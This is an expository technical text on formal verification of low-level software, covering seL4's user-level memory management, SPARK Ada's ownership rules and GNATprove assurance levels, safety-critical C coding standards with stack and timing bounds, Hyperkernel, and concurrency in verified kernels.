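User-level programs have to do the work that the kernel no longer does. On a 64-bit x86 machine, the processor finds a page through four levels of tables. To map the first 4 KiB page into an empty address space, a program must create all four tables, 16 KiB in total, and install them in order. If one is missing, the mapping call fails. Programmers also have to plan their revocations. If a process revokes a region that holds its own thread control block, it may destroy itself partway through and leave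 the revocation unfinished. The manual advises designing the system so that this cannot happen.

Requests for memory can still fail, but they now fail in the retype call, and the calling program has to handle the failure. Heiser and his co-authors acknowledged that the allocator remains part of the trusted computing base even though it runs outside the kernel. The kernel guarantees that objects don't overlap, but it doesn't prevent an allocator from giving two processes capabilities to the same frame, which would let each read the other's data.

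Elkaduwe's team proved, on an abstract model of the kernel, that seL4's mechanisms can keep groups of programs apart permanently if the system starts in a suitable state. In such a state, for example, programs in different groups do not share writable page tables and cannot send each other capabilities. Developers still have to ensure that the first process sets the system up this way, but they can verify the allocator separately, relying on the kernel's proved properties. A mistake in the allocator cannot break the kernel's invariants, because the kernel's proof covers everything a user program might do.

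The allocator can be much simpler if the system never changes after it starts, because it hands out memory once and never has to reclaim any. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, fixes its processes and their permitted interactions when the system is configured, so its users do not have to manage capabilities themselves. Some coding standards for safety-critical C similarly ban heap allocation.

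## Aliasing and ownership in SPARK Ada

Much of the seL4 proof concerns what each pointer refers to and what else a write through it might change. seL4's designers reduced this work with rules for their own kernel, such as the ban on taking the address of a local variable. SPARK has stricter rules, which apply to every program in the language and are meant to prevent harmful aliasing. Aliasing occurs when two names or pointers refer to the same memory.

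### Why aliasing breaks the assignment rule

This C function adds one number to another twice:

```c
void add_twice(int *x, int *y) {
    *x = *x + *y;
    *x = *x + *y;
}
```

Suppose both numbers start at 1. If the pointers refer to different places, the first line sets `*x` to 2 and the second sets it to 3. If they refer to the same place, the first line also changes `*y` to 2, and the second line computes 2 + 2 = 4.

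For a statement to hold after `x := e`, Hoare's method requires the same statement, with e substituted for x, to hold before. For `*x` to be 3 at the end, the second line therefore requires `*x + *y` to be 3, and the first requires `(*x + *y) + *y` to be 3. This is true when both numbers start at 1, so the rule "proves" that the answer is always 3. The proof fails when x and y point to the same location, because the rule replaces `*x` but leaves `*y` alone, as if a write to one could never affect the other.

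Programmers can repair the proof by adding a precondition that the two pointers refer to separate memory. Jaloyan (2017) did this for a similar C function in *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014*, an AdaCore internship report, and a verifier then proved it easily. But a function with ten pointers has 45 pairs that might overlap. In *Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK*, Jaloyan, Moy and Paskevich (2018) called the burden of writing these preconditions acceptable for small functions but overwhelming for those that handle pointer-rich data structures. Automatic provers also have trouble reasoning with so many separation conditions. SPARK's designers therefore chose to reject programs with harmful aliasing before the prover starts.

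### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

Ada is a general-purpose language designed for the US Department of Defense with safety in mind and first standardised in 1983. SPARK is the part of Ada that AdaCore's verifier, GNATprove, can analyse. Developers mark the code that belongs to SPARK and can write the rest of the program in full Ada. Since 2012, Ada has let programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to a procedure, which the program can check as it runs. GNATprove instead tries to prove that they hold for all inputs.

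Early SPARK was much narrower than today's language. The 2005 version had no goto or block statements, as GCC's *SPARK_05* restriction shows, and no pointers. In 2017 Jaloyan still named the lack of pointers as SPARK's main limitation. Programmers can now use pointers under an ownership policy. They can also use forward gotos, but backward gotos remain illegal because they create loops that the verifier cannot easily identify.

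AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* lists the other main limits. Most functions must be free of side effects, so that evaluation order does not change an expression's value and specifications can use functions as mathematical ones. They must also terminate. A programmer can mark a function as exempt from both rules, but may then call it only as the whole right-hand side of an assignment. SPARK excludes controlled types, for which the compiler inserts calls that do not appear in the source code, and restricts concurrency to two profiles of Ada's tasking features, Ravenscar and Jorvik.

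Aliasing can arise even without pointers, when a procedure receives a variable as a parameter and also uses it as a global:

```ada
Total : Integer := 1;

procedure Add_Total_Twice (X : in out Integer) with
  Global => Total;
```

The mode `in out` lets the procedure read and change X, and the `Global` contract lists Total as a variable it also reads. GNATprove rejects the call `Add_Total_Twice (Total)`, because X and Total would then be two names for one variable. It also rejects a call that passes one variable for two parameters that the procedure may change. A call may pass the same number for one parameter that the procedure can change and another that it only reads, because the procedure reads from its own copy. So if a SPARK version of `add_twice` takes Y as a read-only number, calling it with the same variable for both parameters always gives 3.

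### Move, observe and borrow

Ownership is a rule that at any time memory has either one writer or any number of readers. In SPARK, each piece of memory on the heap has one owner, which is a variable or part of a larger structure. A linked list shows how this works. Ada calls pointers access types, so a list of numbers looks like this:

```ada
type Cell;
type List is access Cell;
type Cell is record
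   Value : Integer;
   Next  : List;
end record;
```

Let L be the list 1, 2, 3. L owns the first cell, whose `Next` field owns the second, and so on. If the program executes `M := L`, ownership moves to M. The machine copies only an address, but from then on GNATprove rejects any attempt to read or change the list through L, until the program assigns L a new value. The program can also move part of a list. The following lines remove the second cell:

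```ada
T : List := L.Next;   --  T owns cells 2 and 3; L keeps cell 1
...
L.Next := T.Next;     --  L owns cells 1 and 3; T keeps cell 2
T.Next := null;       --  cell 2 no longer refers to cell 3
Free (T);             --  the program gives back the memory of cell 2
```

`Free` is the programmer's name for Ada's standard deallocation procedure. Without the last line, GNATprove would report a possible memory leak when T goes out of scope. It also reports the first line unless it can prove that L is not null at that point.

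To search a list, which requires only reading, a programmer declares an observer, such as `C : access constant Cell := L`, and steps through the cells with `C := C.Next`. While the observer exists, the program can read the list through both `L` and `C` but cannot change it through either. Several observers can exist at once.

Changing a list in a loop is harder. If the loop variable took ownership of the list, then each step to the next cell would lose the previous one for good, and the procedure could never hand the list back. Dross and Kanig, in *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK*, describe the solution, which is a borrower:

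```ada
declare
   Y : access Cell := X;
begin
   while Y /= null loop
      Y.Value := 0;
      Y := Y.Next;
   end loop;
end;
```

Because `access Cell` is an anonymous type, GNATprove treats the first assignment as a borrow. The program cannot use X until Y goes out of scope, when X regains ownership of the whole list. A borrower can only move deeper into the structure it started from, so GNATprove can always determine which object it borrows from.

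### Treating a pointer as a value

These rules allow the prover to ignore memory addresses. GNATprove models a pointer as either null or the value it points to. The list L is the nested value (1, (2, (3, null))), and `M := L` copies all of it. If the program could then change the list through M and read it through L, the model would be wrong, because the real L would show the change and the model's L would not. Ownership makes that read illegal, so this difference cannot be observed in a legal program.

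Jaloyan and colleagues illustrate the gain with a procedure that executes `Y.all := X.all + 1`, where `.all` means the value a pointer refers to. Its postcondition is `Y.all = X.all + 1`. In the prover's model, the assignment changes the value inside Y and leaves X as it was, so the postcondition follows directly, without any annotation stating that X and Y are separate. If they were the same pointer, the postcondition would require a number to equal itself plus one.

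SPARK permits pointers to be compared only with null, because the result of comparing two pointers would depend on their addresses. Otherwise, two pointers to separate copies of the number 5 would be equal in SPARK's model but unequal when the program ran.

A borrower creates an alias, so GNATprove must track how the borrower relates to the original list. Suppose X is the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and the program moves the borrower Y two cells along and writes 42 there. GNATprove treats Y as a separate value and records that X consists of 1, then 2, then whatever Y holds when the borrow ends. Y then holds 42, 4, so X is 1, 2, 42, 4.

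In a loop, the tool cannot work out this relation, so the programmer has to state it in an invariant. Dross and Kanig do this with a pledge, a statement that will hold when the borrow ends, whatever the program writes through the borrower before then. For the loop that sets every element to zero, the pledge after C passes is that the first C elements of X will be 0 and the rest will be whatever Y holds. After two passes over 1, 2, 3, 4, the first two elements are 0 and Y holds 3, 4. "The third element of X is 3" is true then, but it is not a valid pledge because the next pass will set that element to 0.

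Jaloyan and colleagues proved that an early version of the ownership rules is sound. They gave each path through memory, such as `L.Next.Value`, one of four permissions (read and write, read only, write only, or none). They showed that whenever two different paths lead to the same address and one has permission to write, the other has no permission. The proof covers only terminating programs in a miniature language with records, pointers, loops and procedure calls. They also ran the new check on test suites that included 17,041 tests for AdaCore's Ada compiler and 2,087 for SPARK. This exposed 30 regressions, mostly involving object-oriented features that the check could not yet handle. These results are reassuring about the design, but they don't cover today's rules, which are considerably more permissive.

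### What SPARK took from Rust

Controlling aliasing through ownership is an older idea than Rust, but Dross and Kanig credit Rust with showing that it could work in a widely used language. Before that, adding pointers to SPARK had seemed impossible without giving up the ban on aliasing. Rust's compiler enforces the same principle as SPARK, one writer or many readers, and both languages let programmers put code that breaks the rules in marked sections.

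Safe Rust references cannot be null, but SPARK pointers can be, so GNATprove has to prove that the program never dereferences a null one. Rust normally frees memory automatically when its owner goes out of scope, whereas SPARK programmers free it by hand and GNATprove checks for leaks. *Safe Dynamic Memory Management in Ada and SPARK* proposed using ownership to reclaim memory automatically in Ada as well.

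Rust has a detailed system of lifetimes, which describe how long a reference remains valid. SPARK's designers wanted rules that were simpler to verify and needed no new keywords. As a result, a SPARK programmer cannot borrow one of two lists depending on a condition, which Rust permits. SPARK is more permissive than Rust in letting a procedure move a value out of a parameter, as long as it puts one back before it returns. Jaloyan and colleagues point out that a procedure to swap two values can therefore be written in ordinary SPARK, while the Rust version relies on unsafe operations.

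Rust's compiler does not prove that a program computes the right result, so researchers have built separate verifiers. One of them, Prusti, lets programmers add preconditions and postconditions to Rust code. Dross and Kanig found that Prusti gives similar guarantees to SPARK and needs a similar amount of annotation. Prusti translates Rust's ownership information into statements that its verifier processes, whereas GNATprove checks ownership first and leaves memory out of the proof.

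### A contract on its way through GNATprove

The SPARK version of the opening example, with a postcondition, looks like this:

```ada
procedure Add_Twice (X : in out Integer; Y : in Integer) with
  Post => X = X'Old + 2 * Y
is
begin
   X := X + Y;
   X := X + Y;
end Add_Twice;
```

`X'Old` is the value of X when the procedure starts. GNATprove first checks that the code obeys SPARK's rules. It then runs flow analysis, which follows the possible paths through the code without considering actual values. Flow analysis checks, for example, that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and that if a procedure's contract lists the global variables it may use, the procedure uses no others.

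Next comes proof. GNATprove uses Why3, a verification platform, to turn the program and its contracts into formulas called proof obligations, which Why3 passes to SMT solvers such as CVC5 and Z3. For `Add_Twice`, one obligation is that (X + Y) + Y equals X + 2Y, which is easy. Others require each sum to fit in 32 bits. As with the loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, these fail until the programmer adds a precondition:

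```ada
Pre => X in 0 .. 1_000_000 and Y in 0 .. 1_000_000,
```

No result can now exceed 3,000,000, and the proof succeeds. GNATprove checks the precondition at each call to `Add_Twice` and uses the postcondition to determine the call's effect. For example, if A and B are both 1, the contract implies that A is 3 after `Add_Twice (A, B)`.

A check can fail because the code is wrong or because the prover lacks information, such as a loop invariant, a more precise type or a postcondition on another procedure. It can also fail because a property is true and fully specified but too hard for the solvers. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, this happens mostly with floating-point numbers and with integer operations such as division. The user can then add intermediate assertions or ghost code, which exists only to help the proof. As a last resort, the user can write a justification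 that tells GNATprove to accept the check, and reviewers can examine it later. AdaCore warns users against changing a program just to make a proof succeed.

### From Stone to Platinum

AdaCore defines five levels of assurance, each of which includes the guarantees of the one before.

| Level | What it establishes | Where AdaCore recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's rules | Only as a step towards Bronze |
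| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, and no interference between parameters and global variables | As much of the code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflows, division by zero or access outside an array | The default for critical software |
| Gold | Chosen integrity properties, such as permitted changes between states | Parts with specific safety or security needs |
| Platinum | The code fully meets its functional requirements | Parts with the strictest requirements |

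seL4's functional-correctness proof corresponds roughly to Platinum, which AdaCore says is seldom applicable because of its cost. A team can stop at Silver and still rule out buffer overflows, a common way for attackers to take over a program. Most of the obligations at this level come from Ada's own rules, so the team does not have to specify what the whole program should do.

Silver can also make a program faster. Ada compilers normally insert checks that stop the program when an index is out of range or a sum overflows. Once GNATprove has shown that none of these checks can fail, developers can compile the program without them. AdaCore, which sells the tools, describes the resulting speed as comparable to C or assembly. Removing the checks when a proof is incomplete is risky, because an error that would have stopped the program may corrupt data instead.

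Analysing a large program can take up to an hour at Bronze and a few hours at Silver, and AdaCore guarantees that the analysis finishes. Dealing with false alarms can take substantial effort at first, especially in code whose developers never planned to verify it.

Dross and Kanig measured how much annotation pointer-based programs need, using six examples of their own. The largest implemented red-black trees, a kind of balanced search tree, in 611 lines, of which 107 were specification, 384 were ghost annotations and 120 were ordinary code. GNATprove generated 920 checks for it and proved them in 258 seconds. In the other five examples, ghost annotations made up between 3 and 17 per cent of the lines, and the analysis took at most 24 seconds. These programs are small and were written by experts on the tool, so the figures are weak evidence of what an ordinary team would need for a large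 system.

Dross and Kanig wrote new examples because existing SPARK programs had no pointers and existing Ada programs usually broke SPARK's rules. In 2017, however, Jaloyan reported that a device driver library and a string library needed only minor changes to pass the ownership check. AdaCore now advises that pointer-heavy code must be rewritten or have its pointers hidden from the analysis, and that this may be difficult.

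Industry was using SPARK long before the language had pointers. Praxis, the British company that then maintained SPARK, used it for Tokeneer, a demonstration system for the US National Security Agency that controls entry to a secure room. Tokeneer has about 10,000 lines of SPARK code. Praxis later built iFACTS, which has more than 200,000 lines and helps British air-traffic controllers spot conflicts between flight paths. The iFACTS proofs mainly concerned the absence of run-time errors, which is now the goal of the Silver level. For Tokeneer, the developers also proved selected security properties, as at the Gold level. More recently, NVIDIA has adopted SPARK for some security-critical firmware.

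Certification gives companies another reason to use it. Standards for avionics and railway software allow proof to replace some kinds of testing, so AdaCore presents proof as a cheaper alternative to unit testing.

### What remains awkward, and what GNATprove assumes

In a doubly linked list, each cell points to the next cell and the previous one, so most cells have two pointers to them. This breaks SPARK's single-owner rule. seL4 uses such lists for its scheduler queues and for the records that link its capabilities, so a programmer could not write either in SPARK with the usual pointers.

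AdaCore's *Declarations and Types*, a chapter of the current SPARK reference manual, suggests storing the pointers in an array and using array indices as the links, but concedes that the result may be harder to reason about. The original problem can then return in another form:

```ada
A (I) := A (I) + A (J);
A (I) := A (I) + A (J);
```

If every element of A is 1, then A (I) ends up as 3 when I and J differ, and as 4 when they are equal. The prover handles both cases correctly, but the programmer may have to write an invariant showing which indices differ.

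SPARK also excludes user-defined storage pools, which Ada programmers use to write their own memory allocators. Drivers often have to turn a numerical address into a pointer. GNATprove accepts this for some kinds of pointer, but assumes that the pointer is valid and that no other pointer conflicts with it. It warns the user to confirm both by other means. It does not detect aliasing between two variables that a programmer deliberately places at the same address.

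GNATprove also assumes, without checking, that the program never runs out of memory. Users have to make sure that their justifications are correct and that any code outside SPARK behaves as its contract states.

Contradictory contracts are a subtler danger. For example, no function can satisfy a postcondition that requires its result to be both greater and less than its input. If the prover assumed this postcondition while checking a caller, it could prove any claim, even a false one. GNATprove checks for such contradictions, but AdaCore acknowledges that some may still make the analysis unsound.

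Even a complete proof at Platinum shows only that the code meets its written specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write security software in SPARK, lists three questions that remain open: whether the specification captures the standard it comes from, whether the algorithm is secure, and whether the running program leaks information through side channels such as timing.

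## Limits on loops, recursion and allocation in C code

Many developers of safety-critical software work in C rather than SPARK, and they usually follow a coding standard, a list of rules about which features to avoid and how to use the rest. Some rules concern only readability, while others let a tool calculate, before the program runs, how much memory and time it can use.

### Ten rules from NASA and the MISRA standard

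Holzmann (2006), who led the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), complained in *The Power of 10* that most coding standards had well over 100 rules, had little effect on what developers did, and rarely allowed thorough checks by tools. He proposed ten strict rules instead.

| Rule | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No goto, no long jumps, no recursion | Bounds on stack use and running time |
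| 2 | A fixed upper bound on every loop, which a tool can prove | No runaway code |
| 3 | No heap allocation after initialisation | A bound on memory use |
| 4 | Functions of at most about 60 lines | Each function is understandable as a unit |
| 5 | At least two assertions per function on average | Tests catch more defects |
| 6 | Data declared in the smallest possible scope | Fewer places where a value can change |
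| 7 | Checks on return values and parameters | Errors reach the caller |
| 8 | Preprocessor only for header files and simple macros | Tools can read the code |
| 9 | One level of pointer dereferencing, no function pointers | Tools can follow data and calls |
| 10 | All compiler warnings on, daily static analysis, no warnings left | Early discovery of mistakes |

Rule 8 also discourages conditional compilation, because ten on-off switches can produce 2^10 = 1,024 versions of a program, each needing its own tests. Under rule 10, programmers have to rewrite code that triggers a false warning, because Holzmann had seen many developers dismiss warnings that later turned out to be right. AdaCore gives SPARK users the opposite advice.

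MISRA C, the best-known standard, began when Ford and Land Rover found that they were separately writing guidelines for C in cars. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* lists MISRA C:2025, published in March 2025, as the current edition. MISRA C is much longer than Holzmann's list, but it too forbids recursion. It bans heap allocation even during start-up, although a project can document and justify exceptions. Its rules on loops mostly govern the form of `for` statements and do not require a fixed bound. The 2025 edition no longer requires a function to have a single exit, as the software company Qt noted. Holzmann never required a single exit, because returning early on an error is sometimes simpler.

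### Calculating the maximum stack depth

Each time a program calls a function, it reserves a block of stack memory, known as a frame, and it releases the frame when the function returns. In this made-up program, the numbers are frame sizes in bytes, and each function calls the ones indented below it:

```
main (32)
    control_step (96)
        read_sensor (48)
            clamp (16)
        filter (128)
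            clamp (16)
    report (80)
        format (200)
```

Let D(f) be the most stack space that function f can need, including the functions it calls. D(f) is f's own frame plus the largest D among the functions it calls, because only one of those calls is active at a time.

- D(clamp) = 16 and D(format) = 200.
- D(read_sensor) = 48 + 16 = 64, and D(filter) = 128 + 16 = 144.
- D(control_step) = 96 + 144 = 240, and D(report) = 80 + 200 = 280.
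- D(main) = 32 + 280 = 312.

So 312 bytes are enough for every input, plus whatever any interrupt handlers need if they share the stack.

The calculation starts with the functions that call nothing and works upwards, which is possible only if the calls never form a cycle. Suppose `format` prints nested records by calling itself once for each further level of nesting. Then D(format) = 200 + D(format), which no finite number satisfies. With n levels, the program needs 32 + 80 + 200n bytes. A 4,096-byte stack can hold 19 levels (3,912 bytes) but overflows at 20 (4,112 bytes). Whoever supplies the record chooses n, so the stack use cannot be bounded from the code alone.

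A programmer can replace recursion with a loop and a fixed-size array that records the position at each level, but then has to decide what the program does when the array is full. A single call through a function pointer can cause the same trouble as recursion, because a tool that cannot determine which functions the pointer may refer to cannot rule out a cycle of calls.

Without a heap, a running program can use new memory only on the stack, so the total memory it needs is its static data plus the stack bound. But programmers must set every array's size in advance for the largest load they expect, which leaves memory unused the rest of the time.

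### Calculating the worst-case running time

Two calls made one after the other can reuse the same stack memory, but their running times add up. Suppose `clamp` takes 10 processor cycles, and `read_sensor` takes 90 of its own plus a call to `clamp`, for a total of 100. `filter` takes 30 cycles of its own, plus 16 passes of a loop at 20 cycles each and a call to `clamp`, for a total of 360. If `control_step` takes 50 cycles of its own, reads 8 sensors and calls `filter` once, its worst case is 50 + 800 + 360 = 1,210 cycles, or 12.1 microseconds at 100 MHz.

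If `control_step` instead kept reading until a sensor reported a valid value, a broken sensor could hold it there for ever. Holzmann's remedy is an explicit limit, even for a loop that should end anyway, such as one that walks along a linked list:

```c
for (i = 0; i < MAX_NODES && p != NULL; i++) {
    sum += p->value;
    p = p->next;
}
if (p != NULL) return ERROR;
```

If a fault links the last node back to the first, the loop still stops after `MAX_NODES` passes and the function reports an error.

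On a real processor, the time an instruction takes also depends on caches and the instructions around it, so a sound analysis needs detailed information about the hardware. The analysis can also greatly overestimate the running time. Suppose a function tests the same condition twice. If the condition is true, the first branch takes 500 cycles and the second 100. If it is false, they take 100 and 500. Adding the slower branch each time gives 1,000 cycles, but every possible run takes 600. To give a tight bound, the analysis has to exclude impossible paths, such as the one that takes the slower branch both times.

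Bernard Blackham, Heiser and colleagues published a worst-case analysis of seL4 in 2011. They said the analysis was helped by the kernel's small size and by properties of its source code that verification required, such as the absence of function pointers. The kernel's pauses during long operations such as revocation also help, because an interrupt waits at most for the longest stretch between two pauses. In 2017 Thomas Sewell, Felix Kam and Heiser used seL4's translation-validation tools to automatically find every loop bound in the kernel's binary and many impossible paths, information that people had usually supplied by hand.

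That analysis applied to Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete, and it could not be extended to newer ones because Arm stopped publishing how long instructions take. Heiser reported in 2026 that his group had recently re-established it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. He considers seL4 the only kernel with memory protection known to have a sound analysis of this kind. The functional-correctness proof does not bound execution time, because it covers only what the kernel computes.

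### What compliance shows

A program can pass a coding-standard checker and still be incorrect. For example, `clamp` could obey all ten of Holzmann's rules even if it returned the lower limit where it should return the upper one. The evidence that compliant code contains fewer faults is also weak.

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied the driver software for a mobile television receiver made by the chip company NXP. Its developers had written about 91,000 lines of C without following any standard. Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA checker on 214 versions and traced whether developers later changed each flagged line to fix a fault. The code violated 72 of the 141 rules in MISRA's 2004 edition. Fixes changed about 17 per cent of all lines, so more than 17 per cent of the lines a useful rule flags should be lines that were later fixed. Nine rules exceeded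 that rate by a statistically significant margin. For 29 rules, no fix changed a line that broke the rule.

Four of the nine successes are doubtful because the code broke each of those rules only twice, once on a line that a fix later changed. About 31 per cent of the time, two lines picked at random would include at least one that a fix later changed.

Changing code to satisfy a rule can also introduce a fault. Boogerd and Moonen assumed that 15 per cent of such changes do, a rate taken from earlier research on fault corrections. They calculated that 61 of the 72 rules would not be worth enforcing at that rate, so full compliance might have made the software less reliable. But correcting a fault is probably riskier than many of the changes needed to comply with MISRA, such as adding braces around a single statement.

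*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) repeated the work on a larger and more mature NXP television component. Ten rules located faults better than chance, but only one of them had also done so in the first project. For 15 of the 88 rules violated, releases with more violations tended to have fewer known faults. This does not show that breaking those rules prevented faults. The researchers pointed out that a developer who fixes a fault and explains the fix in a comment style that MISRA forbids adds violations while removing a fault.

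Violations of the bans on recursion and heap allocation were poor indicators of faults. In the second project, none of the 18 recursion violations or 100 heap violations lay on a line that a fix changed. The same was true of the 44 heap violations in the first project. These are two projects at one company, but the finding is unsurprising, because a recursive function can work perfectly and still make the stack bound impossible to calculate. Holzmann defended his rules mainly as a way to make properties such as termination and safe memory use easier to establish.

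Such restrictions can make it possible for an analyser to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, which is the target of SPARK's Silver level. Astrée, developed by Patrick Cousot and colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, is sound, so if it gives no warnings, the program has no such errors. In 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes without a false alarm.

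That program used neither recursion nor heap allocation, so Astrée could analyse each function afresh at every call and track a fixed set of variables. Astrée's users can also state a maximum running time. If the limit is a ten-hour flight, a counter that rises by one every 10 milliseconds reaches only 3,600,000, so it cannot overflow 32 bits. Cousot's team had tuned the analyser to this family of control programs, so its results on them are weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary C. The analysis also did not show that the software would fly the aircraft correctly.

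### Hyperkernel

In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) applied the limit on loops to a kernel's entire interface, which helped them prove the kernel's functional correctness. They redesigned the system calls of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, so that an SMT solver could check them without hand-written proofs. Every handler, the code that responds to a system call, exception or interrupt, must finish within a small, constant number of steps, however large the kernel's tables are.

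Hyperkernel changes the Unix call `dup` to avoid a loop. `dup` gives a process a second number for a file it already has open, and the Unix standard requires the kernel to choose the lowest unused number. If a process is using 0 to 40, the kernel has to look at 42 slots to choose 41, and the search grows with the table. In Hyperkernel, the process proposes a number and the kernel checks only that slot. The kernel also does not loop over a dead process's pages to free them. Other processes reclaim the pages one call at a time, and the kernel will not reuse the dead process's identifier until that process's page count reaches zero.

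The verifier works on LLVM IR, a simpler language that the compiler translates C into. It unrolls every loop and follows every branch, with symbols in place of actual values, to build a formula for each handler. The unrolling would never finish on an unbounded loop. The verifier then uses the solver Z3 to search for a counterexample to refinement. The handler meets its specification if none exists, and the verifier can usually turn any counterexample Z3 finds into a failing test. The verifier does not have to reason about C itself, so programmers can use goto and fall-through, which seL4's C subset excludes.

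Z3 checked all 50 handlers in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine, and raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change the time. For 7,419 lines of C and assembly, the team wrote 1,067 lines of specification and 197 lines of invariants. Several researchers worked on the project for about a year, mostly trying out designs. They abandoned a first version in Rust partly because each of the kernel's many entry points had to establish ownership of the memory it used. Once the tools were ready, one of the researchers could verify a new system call within an hour.

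The code and its specification once contained the same mistake about when a slot in the file table was free, so the refinement proof could not detect it. The team caught it with a second, more abstract specification, which requires each file's reference count to equal the number of references to it. LLVM IR does not model the stack, so the team wrote a separate checker that builds the call graph from the assembly code and estimates the maximum stack depth. All handlers fitted in a 4 KiB stack. Start-up code and some assembly remained unverified.

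Hyperkernel runs processes in virtual machines to keep the kernel's memory mapping simple. A minimal system call took 490 cycles, compared with 125 on Linux. Handling a page fault took 615 cycles, compared with 2,917 on Linux, because the processor could deliver the fault directly to the process.

The greater drawback was in the interface. Unix calls such as `fork`, `exec` and `mmap` perform too many steps, so libraries outside the kernel have to provide their functions. The Hyperkernel team examined eight relevant bugs that xv6's developers had fixed over 18 months and judged that five could not occur in its kernel. The other three were in `exec`, and could still occur in a library but could not harm the kernel. Like xv6, Hyperkernel lacks threads and shared pages, but unlike xv6 it uses only one processor core. The verifier does not guarantee that the scheduler gives every process a turn.

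Heiser, posting to the seL4 mailing list as Gernot (2018), praised the automation but called Hyperkernel a "toy system" and said that the finiteness requirement kept the approach from scaling. He had a rival kernel to defend, but he had also reviewed the Hyperkernel paper and guided its revision. Nelson and colleagues wrote that their approach was unlikely to scale to an existing kernel, and that it does not suit seL4's revocation, which loops over a structure of unlimited size. Hyperkernel's processes have to take apart piece by piece what an seL4 process can revoke with one call.

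## Concurrency in verified kernels

Hyperkernel uses only one processor core, and seL4's proofs cover only single-core configurations. Both teams were avoiding concurrency, in which several activities overlap in time. Hoare's method works through a program one statement at a time and assumes that nothing else changes the state between statements. That assumption fails wherever another core, an interrupt or another thread can do so.

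### Counting the interleavings

McLeod (2022), in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, gives a small example in which two cores each add one to a shared variable A, which starts at 0:

```
r := A
r := r + 1
A := r
```

Each core has its own register r. The six steps can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 orders. A ends as 2 only in the 2 orders where one core finishes all three steps before the other starts. In the other 18, both cores read 0 and A ends as 1. With ten steps each, two cores have 184,756 possible orders, and three cores have more than five trillion.

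A proof about concurrent code has to cover every order in which the steps can run, though it does not have to list them. Heiser and his co-authors explained the difficulty in 2009 with a fragment of code, A; X; B, where A establishes what X needs and X establishes what B needs. Suppose the kernel is changing a thread's priority. A takes the thread out of its scheduler queue, X is a point at which the kernel yields, letting something else run, and B puts the thread in its new queue.

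Any other activity in the system might run at X, so A must first establish whatever those activities rely on, such as every scheduler queue being well formed. B relies on the thread still existing and being in no queue, so every activity that could run at X must preserve both facts. Some activities cannot, because they may legitimately delete the thread. The programmer must then make B check again that the thread exists.

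The number of such checks grows with both the number of yield points and the number of operations. A kernel with 50 operations and three yield points in each would need the conditions at 150 points checked against all 50 operations, or 7,500 combinations. A kernel that never yields needs none of these checks, and each operation only has to restore the invariants by the time it ends.

### How seL4 stays sequential

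A conventional kernel can yield in the middle of a system call because each thread has its own kernel stack, which keeps the call's local variables until the thread runs again. seL4 has an event-based design with a single kernel stack. It handles each system call, fault or interrupt as one event, and when it returns to user level, the stack holds nothing that a later event needs. If a thread has to wait, the kernel restarts its call later.

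The kernel first checks everything a call requires, then carries out the call in a second phase that cannot fail. A restarted call repeats the checks, so it never relies on results from before the wait.

Interrupts are harder to avoid, because devices raise them at any time. The kernel could disable them whenever it runs, but then an interrupt that arrived during a long operation would have to wait until the end. Enabling them briefly at chosen points would bring back the problem of A; X; B, with interrupt handlers as the other activities. seL4 keeps interrupts disabled and polls instead, which means that at a few chosen points it checks whether an interrupt is pending. If one is, the kernel does the following:

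- It returns through its own function calls to the boundary between kernel and user level.
- It leaves a description of the unfinished operation in the thread's saved registers.
- It handles the interrupt as a new event.
- It restarts the unfinished operation from its checks.

No interrupt handler runs in the middle of another operation, so the C code remains sequential. The kernel had only two preemption points, according to von Tessin's *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation*.

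Most seL4 operations are short enough that the kernel doesn't need to poll for interrupts. The exception is destroying objects, which can take longer because a capability table can be large and its slots may hold the last capabilities to other objects. The kernel must not restart this work from the beginning after each interrupt, or it might never finish. It also can't rely on the thread's registers to record its progress, because user programs can change them.

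The kernel therefore turns the last capability to the object into a "zombie" capability, which records how much of the deletion is done. If an interrupt arrives after the kernel has emptied 400 of a table's 1,000 slots, the restarted call continues with the 401st. If another thread tries to delete the same table in the meantime, it also continues from there, without waiting for the first thread.

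Page faults inside the kernel would also interrupt it. seL4 prevents them by mapping all the memory it might need for its own data into every address space, and the team proved that this mapping is always present. Device drivers, which deal with most of the unpredictable hardware, run as ordinary user programs. The only driver in the kernel is for the timer.

This design lengthens response time. In 2012, Bernard Blackham, Yao Shi and Heiser put the worst-case interrupt latency of such kernels at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of cycles. Fully preemptible real-time kernels, which accept interrupts almost anywhere, take only tens or hundreds. At 1 GHz, the longer latency is 10 microseconds or more, compared with well under one for a fully preemptible kernel. Many control systems can tolerate this delay, but it is too long for a device that needs a response within a microsecond.

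Running with interrupts mostly disabled and using a single stack did not reduce seL4's average speed. Kernel developers had already made both choices for reasons other than verification. Earlier L4 kernels kept interrupts mostly disabled because it made them faster, and some embedded versions adopted a single stack to save memory.

### One lock around the kernel

When several cores share one kernel, disabling interrupts on one core does not stop the others from running kernel code. The smallest change to seL4 to support multiple cores is a big kernel lock, which a core must hold while it runs kernel code. Cores that make system calls at the same time take turns, so in principle the kernel still handles one event at a time.

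Even a single lock around the kernel breaks the existing proof. In *An Evaluation of Coarse-Grained Locking for Multicore Microkernels*, Elphinstone, Zarrabi and colleagues (2016) identify an invariant that no longer holds. On a single core, the kernel can safely change or delete any thread control block or page table except those of the current thread, because nothing else is using them. With two cores, one may hold the lock and delete a thread that is running on the other. If that thread makes a system call, its core has to save the thread's registers before requesting the lock, and may write them into memory that the first core has already reused.

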